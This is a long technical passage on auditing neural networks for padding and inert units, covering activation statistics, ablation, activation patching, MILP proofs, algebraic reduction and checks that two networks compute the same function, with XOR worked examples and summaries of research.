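The next step is to run the network on a sample of inputs and record the value of every unit. Units that stay at 0 are probably silent, units that never change are probably constant, and units whose values stay in the same ratio are probably duplicates. In the example, this picks out s, k, the copies h2 and h3, and the pair p and q. It doesn't pick out u, which varies with the input like any working unit.

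Comparing two units at a time misses relations among three or more. To find them, the auditor can make a table of activations with a row for each input and a column for each unit in a layer, then add a column of ones. The table's rank is the number of linearly independent columns. If a unit's column is a linear combination of the others, the auditor can delete that unit and adjust the outgoing weights of the rest. This check finds the four-unit padding described earlier, in which no two units are copies. It needs many more inputs than units, since a table with 100 rows can't have more than 100 independent columns.

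These findings hold only for the sample. On the four XOR inputs, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and ReLU(2·x1 + 2·x2 − 3) take identical values, but when both inputs are 0.9 they equal 0.8 and 0.6. Serra and colleagues measured how often findings from a sample fail on new images in small image classifiers. Between 32 and 42 percent of the neurons were always on or always off across the training images, and about 1 percent of those changed state on the test images. The true error rate is at least that high, because the test images are also only a sample.

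### Removing one part at a time

Ablation tests whether the output depends on a unit, which activation statistics can't do. The replacement value can again be zero, the unit's average, or its value on another input (resampling). The table gives the largest change in the output over the four XOR inputs. The resampling column uses whichever other input changes the output most.

| Removed | Zero | Average | Resampled |
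|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| h2 or h3 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| u | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| k | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| p or q | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| h2 and h3 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| p and q | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the auditor ranks units by zero ablation, the top three are all padding. The constant unit k comes first because nothing compensates for its missing 6, and averaging or resampling corrects that. Neither corrects the error for p and q, whose effects disappear only when the auditor removes both. (When resampling the pair, the auditor has to take both values from the same other input, or the two will no longer cancel.)

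Duplicates cause a milder error. Each copy of h2 looks half as important as the original, and each of ten copies would look a tenth as important. Ablating one copy at a time can't show that a single copy is enough, because the remaining copy would need a larger outgoing weight to make up for the lost one.

The test takes one pass over the sample for each unit. In a large network most removals will change the output slightly, so the auditor needs to know how much change to expect from any disturbance of that size. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares each ablation in an image model with disturbances that have the same size and position but are unrelated to what the removed block computed. One version keeps the size of every channel's change and scrambles only the signs. If removing a block does no more damage than its matched disturbance,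 the damage is poor evidence that the block's content matters.

### Removing groups

In the last hidden layer, the auditor can find the cancelling pair by removing each unit separately and keeping the sign of each effect. Removing p changes the output by −5·x1, and removing q changes it by +5·x1. Effects in this layer add up, so removing both units must leave the output unchanged. An importance score that averages absolute changes discards the signs needed to detect this.

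In earlier layers, the effects of removing units pass through more activation functions and are no longer additive, so the auditor has to remove units together. A network with 10,000 units has about 50 million pairs, and many more groups of three or more. It is therefore best to start with groups chosen using the activation statistics.

Backup units cause the opposite error. Suppose the original XOR network gains a unit b in a second hidden layer, with direct connections from the inputs:

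```
b = ReLU(x1 + x2 - h1)
y = h1 - 2*h2 + b
```

When both inputs are between 0 and 1, h1 equals x1 + x2, so b is 0 and removing it changes nothing. Removing h1 instead also changes nothing, because b then equals x1 + x2 and replaces h1. Removing both leaves −2·h2, which gives the wrong output on three of the four XOR inputs. Deleting every unit whose removal on its own changes nothing will therefore break this network. The safe procedure is to delete one unit and then test the others again.

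Language models contain similar backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies how GPT-2 small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads do most of the copying of the right name. Removing all three lowers the model's preference for the right name over the other one by only 0.28 from 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as their individual effects would suggest.

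Gong and colleagues prove that single-unit measurements on the intact model can't always distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant part. Their method measures the effect of removing each candidate head, first with the main heads in place and then without them, and ranks candidates by how much the effect increases. With 141 candidates this takes 284 evaluations, compared with 10,296 to test every pair of the model's 144 heads. The method ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best of the compared methods that used only the intact model.

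But the auditor has to know the main heads already. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40 percent, worse than guessing.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) disputes part of the usual account of self-repair on this task. It argues that what looks like repair is opposition already present in the intact model, and that all seven heads fitting its account are counterweights. A counterweight is active in ordinary use, so it is more like one half of a cancelling pair than like b. The paper also treats zero and average ablation as different doses of the same intervention, which is another reason to report the replacement value.

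A dormant backup such as b is inert by the definition used here, since the intact network computes the same function without it. An auditor can leave it out of an effective score for that network. But the reduced network will give wrong predictions for edits that disable the main path.

Once the auditor has a list of apparently inert units, deleting them all at once will expose any backup whose main path is also on the list. Deleting random subsets is less reliable. If two units on the list back each other up, a random half of the list contains both a quarter of the time, so 20 draws will almost certainly catch them. If ten units back each other up and any one is enough, 20 draws have only about a 2 percent chance of producing a subset that includes all ten.

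Random subsets are more useful for the reverse problem, where deleting a long list leaves the output unchanged only because the missing contributions cancel on the tested inputs. Pruning can produce a spurious circuit this way. Deleting only parts of the list breaks the cancellation. A stronger test searches for the subset whose removal damages the output most. The search should choose one subset for a whole batch of inputs, because otherwise it can exploit noise in individual inputs.

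The pair p and q is inert but will fail both tests, because some subsets contain only one of the two. So a failure doesn't prove that the units are needed. The auditor should then look for a reason in the weights, such as identical incoming weights, before deleting the units together.

### How patching can activate a silent part

Resampling is also the basis of activation patching, in which researchers copy a value from one run of a model into another to see whether the output follows it. They often patch a direction, which is a weighted combination of units, because models seem to store many properties that way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that two inert parts can make such a patch succeed. Their example is a network that returns its input:

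```
a = x
b = 0*x
c = x
y = 0*a + 2*b + c
```

The value of x reaches the output only through c. The unit a is unread (Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected), and b is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed (they call it dormant). We run the network on x = 1 and patch the direction that weights a and b equally, using its value from a run on x = 5. The patch sets a + b to 5 and leaves a − b at 1, so a = 3, b = 2 and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. This makes a and b appear to carry the input to the output, although neither does in a normal run. Patching both units completely would give a = 5 and b = 0, and the output would stay at 1.

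The researchers found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, on the task with Mary and John. In one feed-forward block, they trained a direction to make the model behave as if the names were in the other order. Patching this direction removed 46.7 percent of the model's preference for the right name, although patching the whole block slightly increased that preference. The block has 3,072 units that write to 768 channels, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activity have no effect on anything later. When the researchers removed the part of their direction that lay in those dimensions, its effect fell to 13.5 percent. A direction in the model's main channels kept most of its effect after a similar removal, falling from 140.7 percent to 127.5 percent.

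In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this test can reject good explanations. They apply it to c, the unit that really carries the input. After they remove the disconnected part of that direction, patching from 5 into 1 gives an output of only 1.8. This calculation is flawed because it leaves the remaining vector shorter than length 1. Makelov and colleagues patch along the whole line that the vector spans, which gives exactly 5. But the misleading direction also gives 5, because the network has a single output and so only one direction is left after the removal. The test therefore can't separate the two directions in this small network.

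Wu and colleagues make two better arguments in their reply. The first is that nothing keeps a model's natural activity out of directions that later layers ignore, so a perfectly good direction can have a large disconnected part. The second is that the patch in GPT-2 changed the model's answer only 4.2 percent of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several parts often share a job, so three parts that each have half the required effect could together change the answer.

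The two groups disagree mainly about whether to call the effect an illusion. Wu and colleagues see it as a fact about how the network can behave, which may be right. But an auditor wants to know what the network uses on ordinary inputs, and a successful patch doesn't establish that.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses the term "hidden pathway" for any part that is inactive on natural inputs but affects behaviour under an intervention. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. In the simplest version, they added silent units, each with a threshold just above the highest value that any benchmark prompt produced. The models' answers to those prompts stayed the same. Switching the pathways off showed which interventions had relied on them.

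Trained patches relied heavily on the planted pathways. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", between 81 and 100 percent of successful patches worked mainly through pathways that pushed individual units outside their normal range. Checking whether the patched values looked natural did not help because simple distance measures did worse than chance on this task. Limiting every later unit to its normal range and rerunning the patch worked much better, except when the pathway used an unusual combination of individually normal values.

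In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions depended on units outside their normal range, which gives some support to Wu and colleagues. But in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 percent of the successes from one deliberately restricted search on a grammar task depended on such units. Both figures could be too low because the check can miss pathways that stay within normal ranges. An auditor can avoid part of the problem by deleting silent and unread units before patching.

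### Proof over an input domain

Statistics and ablation can show that a unit was inactive on the tested inputs, but not that it will be inactive on every input. For a unit in the first hidden layer, such as s, proving this takes one line, as shown earlier.

Later layers are harder because their inputs depend on each other. Suppose the XOR network has a unit ReLU(h2 − h1) in a second hidden layer. This unit never fires, because h2 never exceeds h1 on the same input. A simple bound can't prove this because it treats h1 and h2 separately. Since h2 can be as high as 1 and h1 as low as 0, it allows the difference to reach 1. To prove that the unit never fires, the auditor needs a method that tracks h1 and h2 together.

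Mixed-integer linear programming does this by describing each ReLU unit with an on-off variable z:

```
g = w·h_prev + b = h - h_off
0 <= h     <= H * z
0 <= h_off <= H_off * (1 - z)
z = 0 or 1
```

Here h is the unit's output, and H and H_off are limits large enough never to matter. If z is 1, h_off must be 0 and the unit outputs g. If z is 0, the unit outputs 0 and g is zero or negative. A solver finds the largest and smallest possible g over the input domain. If the largest is zero or less, the unit never fires. If the smallest is zero or more, the unit always outputs g, so it is linear on this domain.

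Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020), in *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, used these bounds to shrink classifiers of handwritten digits without changing their output for any image with pixel values between 0 and 1. They trained the networks with different penalties on the absolute size of the weights. For two hidden layers of 100 units, the averages were:

| Penalty | Accuracy | Hidden units removed | Time per network |
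|---|---|---|---|
| none | 98.00% | 0% | 385 seconds |
| 0.0001 | 98.14% | 14.9% | 456 seconds |
| 0.0005 | 97.14% | 30.8% | 421 seconds |

None of the removed units ever fired. This matters for sparsity scores because the penalty on absolute weights, a standard way to make networks sparse, also produced silent units here. Networks trained without the penalty had no units that the method could remove.

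The 2021 study sped up the search by trying to disprove stability, which is easier than proving it. Two inputs are enough to show that a unit is sometimes on and sometimes off. The solver looks for inputs that put many units in a state not seen before, and crosses those units off. When it proves that no such input is left, every remaining unit is stable. On classifiers for CIFAR-10 photographs, the new method was typically 183 times faster than the earlier one. It handled networks with five layers of 100 units or two layers of 800. It could remove up to 56 percent of the connections in CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with a penalty that didn't reduce accuracy.

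How much structure an auditor can prove removable depends on the input domain. A domain that allows any pixel values between 0 and 1 includes every possible grey image, and a unit may fire on some of those images but never on a digit. A narrower domain should make more units removable, but the auditor then has to justify excluding the other inputs.

Lahav and Katz (2021) took this much further in *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification*. They studied networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, each with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units. They could remove only 4.2 percent of the neurons without changing the output anywhere in the input domain. For one network, they then divided the range of each input into eight parts, which gave 8^5 = 32,768 slices of the domain, and simplified a copy of the network for each slice.

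Using integer programming alone, the researchers found that they could remove an average of 67.3 percent of the neurons in a slice. In 50 randomly chosen slices, they also ran 100,000 random inputs to rule out candidates quickly, then checked the rest with a verifier, a program that proves properties of networks, allowing up to four hours per query. This raised the average to 82.5 percent. That figure includes 12.3 percentage points from neurons whose removal preserves the network's choice of action but not its numerical output. Without them, the average was 70.2 percent.

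The backup problem appeared here too. Lahav and Katz first tested whether removing each neuron alone would preserve the network's choice, then tried to prove that a large set of such neurons could be removed together. They succeeded in only three quarters of the slices they checked.

A neuron that is inert in each of two slices may be always on in one and always off in the other, in which case it isn't inert in the original network. Slicing therefore doesn't show that the original network was mostly padding. It produces many small networks instead of one, and an auditor shouldn't report their average size as the effective size of the original. Slicing may still help an analyst who cares about only one region of inputs. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) describes how verifiers use the same idea internally, identifying neurons that are stable on the part of the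 domain they are examining.

These studies cover networks with at most 1,600 hidden units, and Serra and colleagues say that their solver-based method doesn't apply to very large networks. *SimCert* (2026) reports that researchers still mostly check pruned networks by testing them, and that existing tools for proving a bound on the difference between two networks don't support pruning. Ablation has scaled much better. Gong and colleagues tested their ablation on eight models besides GPT-2, and Liu and Chen ran 1.4 million interventions. An auditor of a language model will probably have to combine proofs about the weights with tests on samples.

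### Algebraic reduction

The last step simplifies the weights themselves. For a ReLU network, the auditor applies these rules until none of them changes anything:

- Delete any unit whose outgoing weights are all zero.
- Delete any unit that provably never fires.
- Delete any constant unit after adding its contribution to the biases of the next layer.
- Divide each unit's incoming weights and bias by their norm, and multiply its outgoing weights by the same number.
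- Merge units with identical incoming weights and biases by adding their outgoing weights.
- If every unit in a layer is linear on the domain, multiply its weights into the next layer and delete it.

The fourth rule cancels any rescaling. It also lets us recognise duplicates with different incoming weights, such as the two units that carried 0.3 and 0.7 of h2. In the running example, merging h2 and h3 restores the outgoing weight of −2. Merging p and q gives a unit with an outgoing weight of 0, which the first rule deletes. Only h1 and h2 are left, and their six weights match the original ones up to scale.

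Serra and colleagues add a more powerful rule for units that are always linear. If such a unit's incoming weights are a combination of those of other linear units in the layer, its value is:

```
h_i = b_i + sum over k of  alpha_k * (h_k - b_k)
```

The auditor can delete unit i, add alpha_k times unit i's outgoing weight to the outgoing weight of each unit k, and add the constant part to the next layer's bias. The printed algorithm in the 2020 paper adds the b_k terms instead of subtracting them, so implementations should follow the paper's proof.

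In the four-unit padding from earlier, for example, ReLU(−x1) and ReLU(−x1 − 1) never fire when x1 is between 0 and 1, while ReLU(x1) and ReLU(x1 + 1) are linear and differ by 1. The auditor can delete the first two and merge ReLU(x1) into ReLU(x1 + 1). The merged unit has outgoing weight 1 − 1 = 0, so it can be deleted too, and the merge lowers the bias by 1, which cancels the 1 that the padding added. With the sign from the printed algorithm, the output would be too high by 2.

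On a domain that includes inputs as low as −2, none of the four units is stable, so this rule fails. The auditor then needs the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, which reduces the units to x1 − (x1 + 1) + 1 = 0.

A reduction can also go too far. *Linearity-based neural network compression* (2025) describes how to remove any linear unit by giving its inputs directly to the next layer. When both inputs are between 0 and 1, h1 is linear, so the XOR network becomes:

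```
y = x1 + x2 - 2*ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1)
```

The output is the same, but h1 contributed to it, and removing h1 created two connections that skip a layer. If the rules allow this, the effective score describes a rearranged network instead of the original without its inert structure. The auditor should therefore settle the list of rules before scoring anything, and can reasonably exclude rules that add connections.

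Reducing the weights takes seconds once the proofs are done, but exact rules miss copies that training or added noise has made slightly different. They are also proven to produce the smallest possible network for only a few architectures.

The table shows which steps find each edit in a ReLU network without skip connections. "Sample" means the step finds the padding, but the evidence that the padding is inert covers only the tested inputs.

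| Edit | Reachability | Activation statistics | Single ablation | Group ablation | Proof | Algebraic reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-zero or unread units | yes | all-zero only, sample | sample | sample | all-zero only | yes |
| Silent units | no | sample | sample | sample | yes | after proof |
| Constant units | yes | sample | sample, but not with zeros | sample, but not with zeros | yes | yes |
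| Duplicates | no | sample | no | no | no | yes |
| Cancelling pairs | no | sample | no | sample | no | yes |
| Identity layers | no | sample, by comparing layers | no | no | yes | after proof |
| Islands | yes | constant ones only, sample | sample | sample | constant ones only | yes |
| Rescaling | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

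## Checking that two networks compute the same function

An audit has to establish twice that two networks compute the same function, once for the padding test and once for the effective score. The padding test compares a network with a padded copy, and a change in the score might be legitimate if the padding altered the outputs. The effective score is computed on a reduced copy. If the reduction removed something the network needs, the score is for a different network from the one submitted.

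The edits and reduction rules in the earlier sections come with proofs, but the proofs don't cover the programs that apply them. A program might reproduce the sign error in the printed algorithm of Serra and colleagues, for example, or omit the gain factor when it widens a transformer. A direct comparison of the two networks catches such mistakes, however the second network was made.

### What counts as the same

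The auditor first has to choose the inputs, the outputs and the tolerance.

Whether two networks count as computing the same function can depend on which inputs are considered, because data rarely fill the whole space of possible inputs. Braun and colleagues point out that the first layer's weights can change freely in any direction that the data don't span. For example, if a corner pixel is black in every image of a dataset, its weights can take any value without affecting the outputs on that dataset. Two otherwise identical networks could have zeros and random numbers for these weights, respectively, and so differ in sparsity. Their outputs would match on the dataset, but not on all images with pixel values between 0 and 1.

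A classifier gives the auditor three outputs to choose from. It computes one number per class, the logit. A function called softmax converts the logits to probabilities, and the class with the highest probability is the top label. Each step discards information:

| Outputs compared | Changes that go unnoticed |
|---|---|
| Logits | none |
| Probabilities | the same number added to every logit |
| Top label | any change that leaves the same class on top |

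Two networks can assign the same label to every input and still compute different functions. In the bypass example from an earlier section, removing the scored part, which had weights of 0.1, lowered the network's output from 1 to 0.9 when exactly one input was 1, but the network still classified all four XOR inputs correctly.

Equal accuracy is an even weaker test. *SimCert* describes pruning as maximising accuracy within a limit on size, which doesn't require the pruned network to make the same predictions as the original. Two classifiers that are each 98 percent accurate can disagree on up to 4 percent of inputs.

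For the tolerance, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, give the two standard definitions:

```
epsilon-equivalent:  size of f1(x) - f2(x) is below epsilon,  for every x in the domain
top-1 equivalent:    f1(x) and f2(x) have the same top label, for every x in the domain
```

If an auditor makes ten edits and each stays within 0.001 of the previous version, the final version could be almost 0.01 away from the original. The auditor should therefore compare the final version with the original as well as the previous version. For an edit that should preserve the network's function exactly, it is best to compare logits and allow only for rounding error.

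### Compressing both networks

For networks with one hidden layer of tanh units, there is a fast and exact test. A network that meets any of Sussmann's four conditions, listed earlier, is reducible, which means that fewer units could compute the same function. Farrugia-Roberts defines the rank of a network as the smallest number of hidden units that could compute its function, and gives an algorithm that always reaches it. Take this network with one input and four hidden units:

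```
y = 5*tanh(2x + 1) + 5*tanh(-2x - 1) + 4*tanh(0*x + 0.5) - 2*tanh(-x + 3)
```

The first stage removes units with an incoming weight of zero. The third unit always contributes 4·tanh(0.5), or about 1.85, so the algorithm deletes it and adds 1.85 to the output bias.

The second stage uses tanh(−z) = −tanh(z) to make every remaining incoming weight positive, then merges units that now match. The second unit becomes −5·tanh(2x + 1) and merges with the first, giving a total outgoing weight of 5 − 5 = 0. The fourth unit becomes 2·tanh(x − 3).

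The third stage removes units with an outgoing weight of zero, which deletes the merged unit:

```
y = 2*tanh(x - 3) + 1.85
```

The rank is therefore 1. The order of the stages matters because the first two units had an outgoing weight of zero only after they merged. Sorting the units puts matching ones next to each other, so the running time is roughly proportional to the number of units.

Compression can also show whether two networks are equivalent. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, converts each network to a canonical form by reducing it, making the incoming weights positive, and sorting the units by incoming weight, then by bias. Two networks compute the same function on all inputs exactly when their canonical forms are identical.

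Older canonical forms don't work for an audit. One that Rüger and Ossen published in 1997 flips signs and sorts units but doesn't merge them. Suppose one padded copy splits 2·tanh(2x + 1) into two units with outgoing weights of 1 and 1, and another uses weights of 1.5 and 0.5. The older method gives these copies different forms although they compute the same function. Rüger and Ossen could reasonably ignore such cases because a network with random weights is almost never reducible, but most kinds of padding make a network reducible.

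Structural scores can also vary widely among reducible networks that compute the same function. Farrugia-Roberts proves that if a function needs at most half of the available hidden units, any two networks of the same size that compute it are connected by a path of at most seven straight segments in weight space, and every network along the path computes that function. A count of zero weights or a modularity score can change at almost every point on the path.

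### Copies that almost match

To catch copies that differ slightly, an auditor can look for a more compressible network nearby. Farrugia-Roberts defines the proximate rank as the lowest rank reachable by changing each weight and bias by at most ε, and proves that deciding whether it is below a given number is NP-complete. No known method solves every case quickly.

The difficulty is in choosing which units to merge. With one input, each unit can be plotted as a point, with its incoming weight on one axis and its bias on the other. A group of units can merge if a square with sides of 2ε covers their points, because the center of the square is then within ε of every point along both axes. Finding the best set of merges therefore means covering all the points with as few squares as possible. Farrugia-Roberts shows that the points can be arranged so that the smallest cover encodes the answer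 to a logic puzzle.

A greedy method is much faster. It goes through the units in turn, adds each to the first group whose founding member is within ε, and otherwise starts a new group. But it can miss merges. With ε = 0.1, two units with equal biases and incoming weights of 1 and 1.15 are too far apart to share a group, but moving both weights to 1.075 would make the units identical. So the greedy count is only an upper bound on the proximate rank.

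The hardness result concerns the worst case, and Farrugia-Roberts warns against overinterpreting it because the proof uses networks built to be difficult. Real networks may well be easier. A more practical problem for an auditor is that merging slightly changes the function, so the merged network still needs an ε-equivalence check. A change of 0.075 in an incoming weight matters far more if the outgoing weight is 100 than if it is 0.01.

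### ReLU networks with one hidden layer

ReLU units can cancel in ways that tanh units can't, so they need a different test. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, give one that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows at most as a fixed power of the network's size. It relies on the fact that a ReLU unit's output bends only where the unit switches on:

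1. Combine the two networks into one that outputs their difference.
2. Group the hidden units that switch on along the same line (or, with more than two inputs, the same plane or hyperplane).
3. In each group, multiply each unit's outgoing weight by the length of its incoming weight vector and add up the results. If the sum is zero, the bends cancel.
4. If every group's bends cancel, the difference is a linear function plus a constant. Evaluate it at one more point than there are inputs, with the points not all on one line or hyperplane. If it is zero at all of them, it is zero everywhere.

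The earlier padding with four ReLU units and no copies is a good test case. After subtracting the original XOR network, what remains is:

```
ReLU(x1) - ReLU(-x1) - ReLU(x1 + 1) + ReLU(-x1 - 1) + 1
```

The first two units switch on where x1 = 0, and their products are 1 and −1. The other two switch on where x1 = −1, and their products are −1 and 1. Each pair of products sums to zero, so the difference between the padded and original networks is linear. This difference equals 0 at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the two networks are equal for every input.

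If the domain is a box, the auditor can ignore any line that doesn't cross the box's interior. For example, the silent unit ReLU(−x1 − x2 − 1) switches on along a line that never enters the square of inputs between 0 and 1. The points in the last step must also come from the box.

### Deeper ReLU networks

Checking that two networks compute the same function becomes coNP-complete once they have two or more hidden layers. One input that gives different outputs is enough to prove that two networks differ, and checking that input is quick. Proving that they are equal means ruling out every such input, and a method that always did this quickly would also solve every problem in NP quickly.

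Stargalla and colleagues prove this by turning logical formulas into networks. Given a formula with n true-or-false variables, they build a network with two hidden layers whose output is positive only very close to an assignment of 0s and 1s that makes the formula true. If no such assignment exists, the output is zero everywhere. Checking whether this network computes the same function as one that always outputs zero therefore determines whether any assignment makes the formula true.

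Canonical forms are also harder to find. In *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, Phuong and Lampert (2020) prove that every architecture whose layers don't get wider towards the output has at least one network whose function is preserved only by reordering and rescaling units. The proof uses the places where that network's output bends to work out which layer each unit belongs to. They state the result more broadly in their abstract, as if it held for all networks with these architectures. Other networks can have further equivalents, and *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* shows that random weights produce such networks with nonzero probability. *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) also finds that the amount of freedom to change weights without changing the function varies between networks of the same architecture.

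The theorem is of little use for padding because it compares two networks of the same architecture. It also excludes the cases an auditor creates, such as zero weights, duplicate units and units that cancel, which Phuong and Lampert call degenerate.

*Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* covers changes that span several layers. It translates each network into a formula in a logic whose truth values range from 0 to 1. Two networks that meet some mild conditions then compute the same function, for inputs between 0 and 1, exactly when one can derive one formula from the other with a fixed set of axioms. The paper's pair of networks with different depths is:

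```
ReLU(1 - ReLU(1 - x))  =  ReLU(x) - ReLU(x - 1)
```

Both sides limit x to the range from 0 to 1. For inputs already in that range, both return x. On those inputs, the extra layer on the left and the second unit on the right do nothing.

Other axioms describe equivalences between layers that are not inert. One of them states in effect that max(x, y) = y + max(x − y, 0) = x + max(y − x, 0). A derivation from such axioms would be an excellent certificate, because a program could check it line by line. But the theorem guarantees only that a derivation exists, and finding one may take a very long time.

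### Searching for a disagreement

In practice, verifiers search for an input on which the two networks disagree. The integer-programming method from the previous section can do this exactly. The auditor encodes both networks with the same input variables and uses the solver to find the largest value of f1 − f2, then of f2 − f1. If both maxima are below ε, the networks are ε-equivalent on the domain. Otherwise the solver returns an input where they differ by at least ε.

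Faster tools calculate bounds on the outputs instead of exact values, but bounding each network separately gives a loose bound on their difference. Suppose we compare the XOR network with an identical copy. For inputs between 0 and 1, h1 lies between 0 and 2 and h2 between 0 and 1, so simple bounds put y between −2 and 2. The same holds for the copy, so these bounds only show that the difference is between −4 and 4. Differential verification instead bounds the difference between matching units, layer by layer. Here h1 and h2 each differ from their copies by 0, so the outputs also differ by 0.

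Teuber and colleagues built VeryDiff, a tool of this kind. In eight of nine comparisons on ε-equivalence, it was typically more than 10 times faster than earlier tools, and in the ninth it was 4.5 times faster. On pruned networks that classify particle jets for CERN, it had a median speedup of more than 300 times over α,β-CROWN, a leading general verifier.

The method needs both networks to have the same depth, and it fills narrower layers with all-zero units, so an all-zero unit in the padded copy lines up with another all-zero unit. Before running it, the auditor should undo any shuffling of units and add any new identity layer to the original as well. Duplicated units are harder to handle because the second copy has no counterpart. If h2 becomes two units with outgoing weights of −1, the simplest bounds allow the outputs to differ by up to 1 in either direction, because they don't include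 the constraint that the two units are always equal.

Differential verification doesn't help with top-1 equivalence, which Teuber and colleagues prove is coNP-complete as well. Where two classes are nearly tied, a tiny difference between the networks can change the label, so a bound on the difference doesn't guarantee that the labels match. Teuber and colleagues propose requiring agreement only on inputs that the network classifies with high confidence. VeryDiff verified 327 percent more cases of this property than α,β-CROWN.

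Because the bounds are loose, these tools sometimes report a disagreement that doesn't exist. The auditor can check by running both networks on the reported input. If they agree, the tool splits the problem into smaller ones, for example by treating a unit's on and off states separately, and tries again. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) improve this step by splitting on whether the difference between two matching units is positive or negative. They tested their method on 817 problems, using the aircraft networks that Lahav and Katz studied and classifiers of digits, photographs and traffic signs. It solved more problems than the alternatives, but it can't settle every case. It compares two runs of a single network on similar inputs, so it would need adapting to compare two networks.

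The aircraft networks have only 300 hidden units each, so an auditor of a language model needs another approach. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) describes Emerge, a system that checks whether two implementations of the same large model agree. It combines their computation graphs into one and applies rewrite rules, each equating two small pieces of computation that always give the same result. If the rules connect the two outputs, the implementations are equivalent.

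Checking equivalence with rewrite rules suits an audit well because function-preserving edits are themselves rewrite rules. An auditor who knows which edits produced the padded copy can check them one at a time, without searching the space of inputs. If the rules fail to connect the two networks' outputs, the networks may still compute the same function, because a rule may be missing.

### Testing on random inputs

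If no proof is available, the auditor can run both networks on random inputs. Suppose they disagree on a fraction p of inputs. The chance of seeing no disagreement in N independent inputs is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5 percent gives the largest p that is still plausible after a clean test:

```
(1 - p)^N = 0.05,   so   p = about 3/N
```

The earlier figure of three thousand inputs comes from this bound. If the two networks agree on all of them, the disagreement rate is below 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. For 99 percent confidence, the bound changes from 3/n to 4.6/n, where n is the number of inputs.

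The inputs must be independent and new. Three thousand words from three documents provide far fewer than 3,000 independent inputs, because neighbouring words share a context. The auditor also shouldn't reuse the sample used to identify the inert units, since a unit that was silent on that sample will look inert again.

Even a careful test cannot rule out rare triggers. The logic-puzzle networks of Stargalla and colleagues are an extreme case. With 20 inputs and one solution, the output is positive in less than one part in 10^26 of the space of inputs between 0 and 1. In practice, random testing would never distinguish that network from one that always outputs zero. The silent units that Liu and Chen planted show that language models can hide triggers too.

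An auditor can do better by searching for inputs on which the networks disagree. For a reduced copy, the obvious inputs to try are those that bring the deleted units closest to switching on. Gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts an input to raise a unit's value, can find them. The auditor can compare the totals that reach the next layer as well as the final outputs. The edits should preserve those totals, and a mismatch in them may affect the output only on inputs outside the sample.

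### Rounding error

Two mathematically equal networks can give different outputs on a computer. Computers store numbers to a limited precision and round after each step, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Padding changes the size of a layer, which can change the order in which the software sums its terms, even if the padding contributes only zeros.

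Usually the effect is tiny, but cancelling pairs with large weights can make it serious:

```
y = h1 - 2*h2 + 100000000*ReLU(x1) - 100000000*ReLU(x1)
```

With inputs of 1 and 0, the output should be 1. In single precision, numbers around 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 100 million to 1 gives exactly 100 million. Subtracting 100 million then leaves 0, so the network no longer computes XOR.

Scaling by powers of two avoids much of the problem, because it causes no rounding unless a number becomes too large or too small to store. For example, a unit can be rescaled by 8 instead of 10. Similarly, widening a transformer from 512 to 2,048 channels with zeros requires a gain factor of exactly 0.5, while widening it to 1,024 requires √0.5, which a computer has to round.

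To set the tolerance, the auditor can measure how much rounding alone changes the outputs. Reordering the units of the original network preserves its function, so any difference it causes is rounding error, and the padded copy should differ from the original by a similar amount. The auditor can also run both networks in double precision, which should shrink rounding errors by a factor of about 500 million compared with single precision, while a real difference will stay the same size. This is especially useful for language models, which often run in 16-bit formats that keep only two or three significant digits.

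The auditor should also compare language models on fixed texts. If two words are nearly tied, rounding can change which one a model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may differ.

A formal proof usually covers only exact arithmetic, so checking for these effects still requires a numerical test of the networks as people will run them.

### Equal functions, different mechanisms

Two networks that compute the same function can still deserve different structural scores, as noted earlier. Consider two networks for XOR:

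```
counter:  y = ReLU(x1 + x2) - 2*ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1)
table:    y = ReLU(x1 - x2) + ReLU(x2 - x1)
```

The counter is the original XOR network. The table works like a lookup table, with one unit for each input whose correct output is 1. Both are correct on all four inputs and have no unneeded units. Neither has any zero weights, but their other scores differ. The counter has an n-cut of 0.86 and an MCC of 0.64, while the table has an n-cut of 1.03 and an MCC of 0.58.

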